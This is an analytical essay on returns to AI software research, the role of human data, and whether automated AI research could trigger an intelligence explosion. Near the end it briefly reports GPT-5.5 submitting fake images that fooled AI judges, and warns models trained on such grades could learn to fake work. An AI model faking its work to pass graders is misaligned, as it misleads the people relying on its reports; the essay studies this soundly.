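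1. One system writes two papers in two months. They double its efficiency, so the same chips can now run two systems.
2. The easy ideas have gone, so the next doubling takes six papers. Two systems need three months to write them.
3. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four systems write in four and a half months.

Progress slows down because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling took 1.5 times as many papers instead, successive doublings would take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on. These times add up to eight months, so the example implies infinite progress by then, though real progress would run into physical limits first.

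The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. An improvement in capability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as having twice as many copies would. In Eth and Davidson's model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 0.7 it takes 35% longer, with r = 1 it takes the same time, and with r = 3 it takes 37% less time. Progress therefore accelerates only if r is greater than 1.

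Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add compute for experiments. Leaving out constants, their model is

research input = labour^α × compute^(1 − α),

growth rate of software = (research input)^λ / software^β.

Here α is the importance of labour relative to experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour is proportional to software, so with compute fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to software^(αλ − β). This rate rises as software improves if αλ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = αλ/β is greater than 1. The median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so r is 1.2.

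### How high r is

Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the number of times software doubled by the number of times research effort doubled. The best data come from image recognition, where Epoch AI measured effort by the number of people publishing papers and estimated r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also cite Epoch AI's central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Their own best guess for r in AI software is about 1 to 4.

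Davidson and Houlden start from the 1.4 and adjust it step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

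Their range around the final figure is 0.4 to 3.6. They say that nobody should trust the exact numbers, because several steps are guesses. They estimate that a software intelligence explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

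These figures are all for a world where AI does all the research. For the present, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising.

### What the models assume about data

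Davidson and Houlden include data in "software", along with algorithms, fine-tuning and everything else except compute. Better data therefore raises software in their model just as a better algorithm does, and AI researchers can supply either. They assume capabilities will keep improving with effective compute as they have in the past. They call this assumption arguably aggressive, because developers may have to start spending a lot of compute on generating good data.

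The models don't need a growing quantity of text. As Davidson explains in his essay for Forethought, they extrapolate the decline in the compute and data needed to reach a given capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. With a fixed number of chips, a developer can't process many more tokens anyway. Davidson concedes that much of the measured progress may have come from better data. If it did, and data becomes harder to improve, the forecasts are too aggressive. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which introduces Epoch AI's work on r, describes training data as abundant.

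### If growing human data caused part of the progress

Davidson and Houlden lower r to account for two kinds of compute that stop growing, but they make no such correction for human data. The following calculation illustrates the effect of adding one.

Suppose software doubled 12 times while research effort doubled 10 times, so r was 1.2. If three of those 12 doublings came from growth in human data, research produced the other nine. Once human data stops growing, another 10 doublings of research effort would bring only nine doublings of software. That would lower r to 0.9, and progress would slow instead of speeding up.

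More generally, if a fraction s of past software gains came from growth in human data that now stops, the returns fall to

(1 − s) × r,

and progress fails to accelerate when s is greater than 1 − 1/r.

| r before the correction | Largest s that still allows acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% |
| 1.4 | 29% |
| 1.9 | 47% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3.6 | 72% |

At Davidson and Houlden's median, a fairly small contribution from human data is enough to prevent acceleration. The effect is less dramatic across their whole range. They spread probability evenly over the logarithm of r, which gives a 58% chance that r is above 1. The chance that the corrected r is above 1 falls to 45% with s at 25%, and to 27% with s at 50%.

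Only gains that research can't reproduce belong in s, such as those from demonstrations of skills that no model has and no program can score, so s shouldn't be set to data's whole share of progress. Most gains from extra text count as compute rather than software progress. Better filters and machine-written exercises count as software, but researchers produced them, and AI researchers could produce more. Patel and Han found that better text brought larger gains than better recipes, but this is weak evidence about s, because most of that improvement may have come from better selection.

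Davidson and Houlden multiply r by about 1.45 to account for improvements made after pretraining, when developers use most of their paid human data. If all those improvements had depended on growing human data, s would be 31% and the median r would fall to about 0.83. The real share for that step must be lower, because it also covers better prompts and tools, which need little new human data. But human data may also have contributed to other steps in their estimate, which would raise s.

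If human data kept growing at its old pace, progress with a corrected r below 1 would slow towards whatever pace the data alone could sustain, rather than towards zero. Progress could be very fast before it slowed. In an example from Eth and Davidson with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes a month and software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months.

Davidson instead expects the loss of human data to make every step of progress harder by about the same proportion, which delays each step but leaves r unchanged. This is reasonable if AI can produce a substitute for the data using a steady amount of extra resources. The formula with s describes gains for which AI has no substitute.

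### The same correction for training compute

In the Forethought essay, Davidson suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed fixed, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. This would halve r, as an s of 50% would, and he thinks it could very plausibly prevent a software intelligence explosion.

Halving the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below 1. Halving Davidson and Houlden's median would be harder to justify, because they have already multiplied r by 9/16 to account for the fixed scale of hardware, and halving it as well would count much of the same effect twice. They got that fraction from two estimates of the doubling time of training efficiency in image recognition, 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis and 16 months in an OpenAI study that looked at a fixed level of performance.

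Anson Ho argues in his newsletter for Epoch AI that existing models overstate r because none of them treats growth in training compute as a source of software progress. Some gains that seemed to come from research, such as the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM, came partly from using more training compute.

Ho also has a reason to raise r. Earlier estimates assumed that software improved threefold a year, whereas his best guess is tenfold. He thinks this change would raise r several-fold, but by the definition above it would raise r about 2.1-fold, because tenfold growth contains 2.1 times as many doublings as threefold growth. Given both points, Ho considers an explosion less likely than he did before studying the question, though he doesn't rule it out.

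The corrections for compute and human data partly offset each other. Ho notes that progress from better data may depend less on the size of training runs, so better training environments might sustain an explosion even with fixed compute. If more of past progress came from data, the correction for compute may be smaller, but the correction for human data is larger unless AI can build those environments without people. A past gain that needed both larger training runs and new human data should be subtracted only once.

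### If research cannot work without human data

The calculation with s treats growth in human data as a source of extra progress. Human data could also be something that researchers need in order to make progress at all. Economists often use a constant-elasticity formula for inputs that depend on each other. As a second illustration, let

R = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where R is research output, L is research labour and H is human data. All three start at 1.

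The value of ρ sets how well labour can replace data. If ρ is 1, extra labour makes up fully for missing data. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes R = √(L × H), so extra labour always helps, though less and less. If ρ is below 0, labour and data are complements. Suppose human data stays at 1 while labour grows without limit. L^ρ then shrinks to zero, and research output approaches a cap of

(½)^(1/ρ) = 2^(−1/ρ).

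| Growth in research labour | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.2 | Output if ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 32 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 1,000 | 24 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No cap | 32 | 2 |

Going from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions would increase research labour roughly 1,000-fold. With ρ at −1, nearly all of the added labour would be wasted.

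Davidson and Houlden raise research input to the power of 0.6 to allow for duplicated work. If R took the place of their research input, even reaching the 32-fold cap would make progress only eight times as fast, and doubling the input would make it only 1.5 times as fast. The pace would then fall, since improvements would keep getting harder to find while research output hardly grew. With any value of ρ below 0, the acceleration therefore ends eventually, however favourable r was at the start.

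The cap would be more severe if it applied to what AI can do instead of how fast research goes. Cunningham and colleagues model data this way, as an input to capabilities alongside algorithms and training compute. If capabilities are measured in the same units as software, a 32-fold cap allows five more doublings, or 15 months of progress at the recent pace that Davidson and Houlden assume. Data can also grow in Cunningham and colleagues' model, because more capable AI raises economic output, which helps pay for more data. They expect this loop to be slower than the one inside AI research.

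The equal weights are an assumption, as is the value of ρ. If human data had a weight of 10% instead of 50%, the cap would be tenfold with ρ at −1 and 100,000-fold with ρ at −0.2, which is so high that it might never matter.

### Why nobody has measured ρ for data

Economists usually estimate ρ from how companies respond to price changes. If human data became twice as expensive relative to researchers and companies hardly cut their purchases of it, that would suggest human data is hard to replace.

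Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well labour can replace research compute. They fitted constant-elasticity formulas to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. The two inputs were substitutes in the baseline version but complements in a version that allowed for the growing size of frontier models. Even the sign of ρ is therefore unclear from this evidence, although chips and researchers both have prices and are fairly easy to count.

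The price and quantity of human data are harder to measure. Text copied from the web has no price, and companies rarely disclose what they pay for the rest. No natural unit covers both a forum post and an hour of a surgeon's time. Research staff and purchases of expert data have grown together at the leading companies, so nobody has seen what happens when research grows a thousandfold and human data stays fixed. ρ could also change as models learn to do more of the experts' work.

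### Why the two calculations can disagree

The fraction s is an accounting share and doesn't measure whether human data is necessary, which depends on ρ. An input whose quantity never grew, such as the ImageNet photographs, has an s of zero even if it is indispensable. A low s therefore doesn't mean that research could outgrow its human data indefinitely.

The two limits would also take effect at different times. A large s lowers r as soon as human data stops growing. A cap may have almost no effect at first, as the first row of the table shows, and become a serious limit only after research labour has grown enormously. If progress accelerated during the first few months of automated research, that would be evidence against a large s but only weak evidence against a cap.

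### Experiments that could help

Ho proposes in the Epoch AI newsletter that researchers repeat the scaling experiments with much more compute and directly measure the gains from better data and post-training. He also suggests testing how much software progress researchers make when they are short of compute.

A similar test could estimate s. Two equal teams of AI agents would spend several months improving the same model with the same compute. One team could buy new human data at the usual rate, while the other could use only the data that existed at the start and anything its agents generated from it. If the first team achieved four doublings of efficiency and the second three, s would be about 25% for that kind of work.

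Estimating ρ would require varying both the amount of human data and the number of agents, the latter by a large factor. With ten times the labour, research output is 3.2 if ρ is 0 and 2.8 if ρ is −0.2. Noise could easily hide that difference, even though output has a cap only in the second case. With 1,000 times the labour, the gap widens to 32 versus 10. Running that many agents would be expensive, and a test lasting a few months might still miss needs for human data that arise only after the field has changed.

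Company records could narrow the range more cheaply. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They also list how strongly capabilities respond to data among the quantities that still need to be estimated. That estimate would measure how much a little more data helps today, but not how quickly the value of extra data would rise as research grew faster than the data supply. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much data is limiting their progress.

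## Whether automated research can proceed without new human data

The growth models don't show whether automated researchers could produce their own substitute for new human data. In a September 2026 essay for Forethought, Davidson argues that they mostly could. He would be surprised if data shortages made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. Reed had argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026) that AI confined to a data centre would not become good at most kinds of work, however well it did AI research.

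Davidson and Reed are partly talking about different stages. Davidson expects AI first to match people at AI research, then to improve very quickly inside the companies that build it, and only then to learn most other jobs. He accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the first stage. Reed mainly disputes that the third stage would follow quickly from the second.

### Davidson's argument

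Davidson starts from the premise that software progress doesn't require ever more text. Reed replies that the record of purely algorithmic gains looks weak, especially when compute is held fixed. Since Davidson concedes that better data may explain much of past progress, he has to show that data could keep improving after people can no longer supply anything better.

**The human-quality ceiling.** This is Davidson's name for the best data that a developer can easily get from human experts or the things they have built. Filtering, expert demonstrations and copies of real software all bring training data closer to the ceiling, but they can't take it further. AI could get past it in two ways:

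- **Checking instead of solving.** A person can set a task they couldn't do themselves, as long as they can recognise success. If a model succeeds after many attempts, the successful attempt is better than anything the person could have demonstrated.
- **Thinking for longer.** Suppose a model plans an experiment well in an hour but badly in a minute. Its developer trains it on the hour-long plans until it can plan that well in a minute, then gives the improved model another hour. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification.

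Both take more resources than copying an expert, so Davidson expects slower progress above the ceiling. He adds that data in many areas has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress hasn't slowed in those areas, the effect is probably small.

Patel and Han report for the Dwarkesh Podcast that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks automated researchers could find many improvements by training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. Progress in data selection might then speed up when AI takes over the work. Patel and Han agree that this is compatible with their results but point out that the stock of text to select from is finite. Selection also depends on the quality of the tests. Apple's researchers found that a filter aimed at ten benchmarks did worse on 39 others, and automated researchers could make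 the same mistake faster.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025) was more cautious about AI building its own training environments. It predicted that any speed-up would be gradual, because models would help people build mediocre environments well before they could build good ones mostly on their own.

Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and programs, as well as the paper that introduced it. If automated researchers invent a replacement, nobody will have written such material about it yet. A person could learn the new design from a few papers, but a model that needs thousands of examples could not. The model might do better research with the old technique than with the superior one it invented. Davidson calls the effort needed to overcome this a "paradigm tax".

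A company could make up for the missing tutorials and exercises by having AI write them, though models often learn less from synthetic text than from human text, or by making models learn more efficiently. In the long run AI could even have the advantage, because thousands of copies could practise a new technique at once. Reed is more pessimistic. He told Transformer that automated researchers would probably be worse at inventing new paradigms in particular.

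A reader of Forethought's newsletter raised a different problem. As the field changes, good researchers have to keep updating their sense of which experiments are worth running, so AI may be unable to match a human research staff until it learns as efficiently as people do. In a footnote, Davidson similarly expects people to keep doing the parts of research for which there is little data, though he thinks AI working alone could get by with constant checking and a great deal of extra thinking. Nobody knows how many resources that would take.

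Davidson infers that an efficient learning method discovered on digital tasks would probably work on other jobs too, because earlier learning methods have transferred. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer was designed for text and also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to understand string theory. AI researchers could test the inference as they go, for example by developing a method on mathematics and code, then trying it on World of Warcraft or specialised accounting software.

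These examples show only that one method can learn many things when data is plentiful. AlphaZero played millions of practice games of both chess and Go, and transformers learned about images from very large collections. Davidson needs a method that stays efficient when data is scarce. People learn that way, which proves it is possible but not that AI researchers would soon find out how to do it. Reed doubts that they could even tell which of two learning methods was better without a varied set of real problems to test them on.

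In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that frontier models train on close to a million times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. Larger models would not close the gap. Patel calculates from the Chinchilla law that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much text as one with the best balance of size and text, or about a seventh using the law's corrected constants. He leaves open whether AI systems that learn this inefficiently could discover how to learn efficiently.

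AI models have made some progress on learning within a task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 easily led ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently AI agents learn unfamiliar interactive environments. But a lead over other models doesn't show how close Opus 5 is to human performance.

### Whether a constant handicap only delays acceleration

Davidson expects the same proportional delay at every step because no step above the ceiling can draw on better human examples, so later steps are at no greater disadvantage than the first. In his example, steps that would have taken four months and one month instead take six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates.

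The table applies several handicaps to three steps that would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months.

| Handicap | First step | Second step | Third step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 21 months |
| Every step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Only the first step takes 1.5 times as long | 18 | 6 | 3 | 27 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

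Davidson is right that a constant handicap does not reduce the acceleration. The third row fits his suggestion that the paradigm tax would end once AI could learn new techniques without a large literature. In the last row, the handicap doubles at each step, which exactly cancels the speed-up.

If the acceleration were weaker, a handicap that grew much more slowly could stop it. At Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2, each doubling of software takes 11% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by about 12% per doubling would stop the acceleration.

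The lack of new human data could well matter more over time. The first new techniques would probably resemble ones that people had written about, so the old literature would still help. Later techniques might build on several that no person had explained, and their results might be harder for anyone to check. But AI-written explanations would also accumulate, and a more efficient learner would need fewer explanations.

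Davidson also considers that data might get steadily harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling. The past trend would then already include a slowdown that ends at the ceiling, so progress past the ceiling would accelerate more than the trend implies. He thinks an abrupt change at the ceiling is more likely. Nobody has measured the handicap or how fast it grows. A company could start by recording how much extra compute and time its models need to become as good with each new technique as they were with the old one.

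### Reed's argument

Reed argues that AI gets good at what it has practised, not at everything at once. He points to models that outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but could not practise law and kept losing at tic-tac-toe. He also cites Mechanize's account of one engineer spending a week building an environment to fix a single failure. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, asks why companies would pay for training in web browsing and Excel if they were close to building a system that learned like a person. Lambert agrees in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that researchers usually solve a domain by focusing on it, and that wider generalisation is messy.

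Davidson accepts much of this for current models, so he thinks the need for data could delay the automation of AI research. He expects automated researchers, once they exist, to change how models learn. Patel acknowledges that inefficient training can be worth paying for, because a company trains a model once and can then use it in billions of sessions.

Reed thinks AI has little data on how most jobs are done, as would be true of coding if there had never been an Internet. In that case, he guesses, making up for the missing code and discussion would take tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is a year of full-time work for five million people. Code on GitHub is the work itself, whereas the web has plenty of advice on running a company but few step-by-step records of anyone doing it. For most jobs, then, training on web text is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary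 instead of chess games. Reed adds that better sample efficiency doesn't help if there is no relevant data.

The thought experiment is a good argument against relying on current methods, but a weaker one against an AI that learns as efficiently as people, who learned to program before the Internet from manuals, colleagues and trial and error. Zero is also an exaggeration for most jobs, since people learn something from textbooks. But they usually finish learning at work, and Reed says that part is missing.

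Reed argues that AI can't simulate the practice, partly because an AI in a data centre may be unable to tell whether it has improved. He cites a finding that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a coding test. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

The Center for AI Safety found a similar problem with freelance work, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The Center calibrated AI judges on older models and had them grade newer ones. The judges ranked the models roughly correctly but overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost 3 and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of about 2.5. In one 3D-modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. If developers trained an AI model on such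 a judge's scores, the AI could learn to fake its work.

Reed's other reason comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that useful economic knowledge is scattered among millions of people. Nobody knows whether customers will want a product until they have the chance to buy it, so a simulator can't contain the answer. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023) made a similar case, citing the 1,600 materials that Thomas Edison tried for his light bulb filament. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in the same article that a more intelligent designer might choose a design that needed little trial and error. Bostrom's reply seems more plausible for a machine part than for a new restaurant.

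Herbie Bradley, whom both Davidson and Reed credit, adds that jobs change as AI takes over parts of them, so recordings of the old work may not show what the next model has to learn. He warns against treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world". Patel instead describes a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves through wide use in the economy.

Davidson replies that AI research is different because AI companies do it themselves. They can see where a model's research goes wrong, write new exercises and check whether the next model does better. Reed grants that coding is an exception for the same reason. But he told Transformer that AI research also takes skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computer clusters, and that much of this knowledge is unwritten. If Davidson is right about AI research and Reed is right about everything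 else, AI could improve very quickly at AI research while remaining poor at other jobs, such as managing a restaurant.

### Recording people at work

The speed of the last stage depends on how quickly companies could collect the missing data. Davidson estimates that, if the whole world cooperated, 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, giving AI about 300 years of experience in each job.

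The quantity is realistic. At 40 hours a week, it comes to about 700,000 hours per job, somewhat less than the human video used to train the robot model DYNA-2. Covering 1,000 jobs would take a million people. Paying them an extra $5 an hour would cost about $3.5 billion, well under the $10 billion that SemiAnalysis expects AI labs to spend on data in 2026.

Four months may also be too short to capture yearly tasks or delayed results. An accountant who records from May to August may never close the books for the year, and a manager's recordings could end before anyone knows whether a new employee has worked out. The recordings could still include enough rare events for an efficient learner, since something that happens to a worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times. For jobs that few people do, Davidson expects AI to learn more slowly by shadowing one person.

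Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs says recordings of experts are probably too unstructured for current training methods. This is a problem for companies that start now, but Davidson assumes automated research has already produced a better learner.

Reed's counterexample is the chip manufacturer TSMC. Even if every employee wore a camera, narrated their work and answered the AI's questions, he expects that:

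1. collecting enough data to begin would take months;
2. the first attempt to use it would fail;
3. developers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data.

He thinks such delays could lengthen the process by several years. More people with cameras would not help much, because chips take months to make and the AI has to wait to see whether a change worked. If each round of recording, training and testing took six months, six rounds would take three years. Davidson's four months cover only the recording in one round. An efficient learner would need fewer rounds, but the chips would take just as long to make.

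Self-driving cars are a precedent for testing that slows development. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, but Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in which safety and other practical limits on each round of testing stretched the cars' development over decades.

Companies may also refuse to share their data, because an AI trained on it could help their competitors. Davidson suggests paying them more than they could earn from keeping it, or giving each company exclusive use of the AI trained on its data. But he also describes how a deal could fail, using an example in which three sandwich companies each earn $1. If all three sell their data, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the company that held out takes $4. An equal share of $9 is $3, so each company would earn more as the only holdout.

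Davidson still guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because once one company adopted it, its rivals would have to follow. Reed mentions that AI companies could instead build their own factories and hire workers to wear cameras. That would avoid the negotiations, but the cost and speed of building and running factories would still limit progress.

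### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics is the easiest case for Davidson's argument, since a program can reliably check a proof without waiting for customer feedback. AI can also learn from the large literature that mathematicians have written. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do in subjects with no automatic check, or how well it could master a field that people had never written about.

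The Remote Labor Index covers work that is much harder to check. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and videos, and human judges compare the results with a professional's work. The 240 projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI did at least as well as the professional.

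The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 led in July. 新智元 reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Fable 5 still fell short on most projects, as Reed would expect. But scores rose more than sixfold in about nine months, which is surprisingly fast if AI can learn such work only through slow deployment. We can't tell from the scores what caused the rise. Anthropic may have bought a lot of practice data for these kinds of work, which would fit Reed's account, or Fable may have generalised from other training, which would fit Davidson's.

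Some of the improvement also came from how the agents worked. In the July tests, a second agent reviewed each result as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. This gives some support to Davidson's idea that AI can produce better examples by using more compute.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch's staff study AI rather than build it, but their work is probably closer to AI research than most freelance projects.

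All these results come from models built while people still did much of the research, so they can't show how well fully automated researchers would manage without new human data. A developer could test this more directly by buying no new data for a few fields, such as architecture and audio production, while its AI researchers improved the model in other ways. Human judges would compare the model's progress in those fields with its progress in fields where the developer kept buying data. Similar progress in both would count against Reed's claim that skill needs practice. If the model hardly improved in the fields without new data, that would suggest better learning methods don't transfer as easily as Davidson expects.
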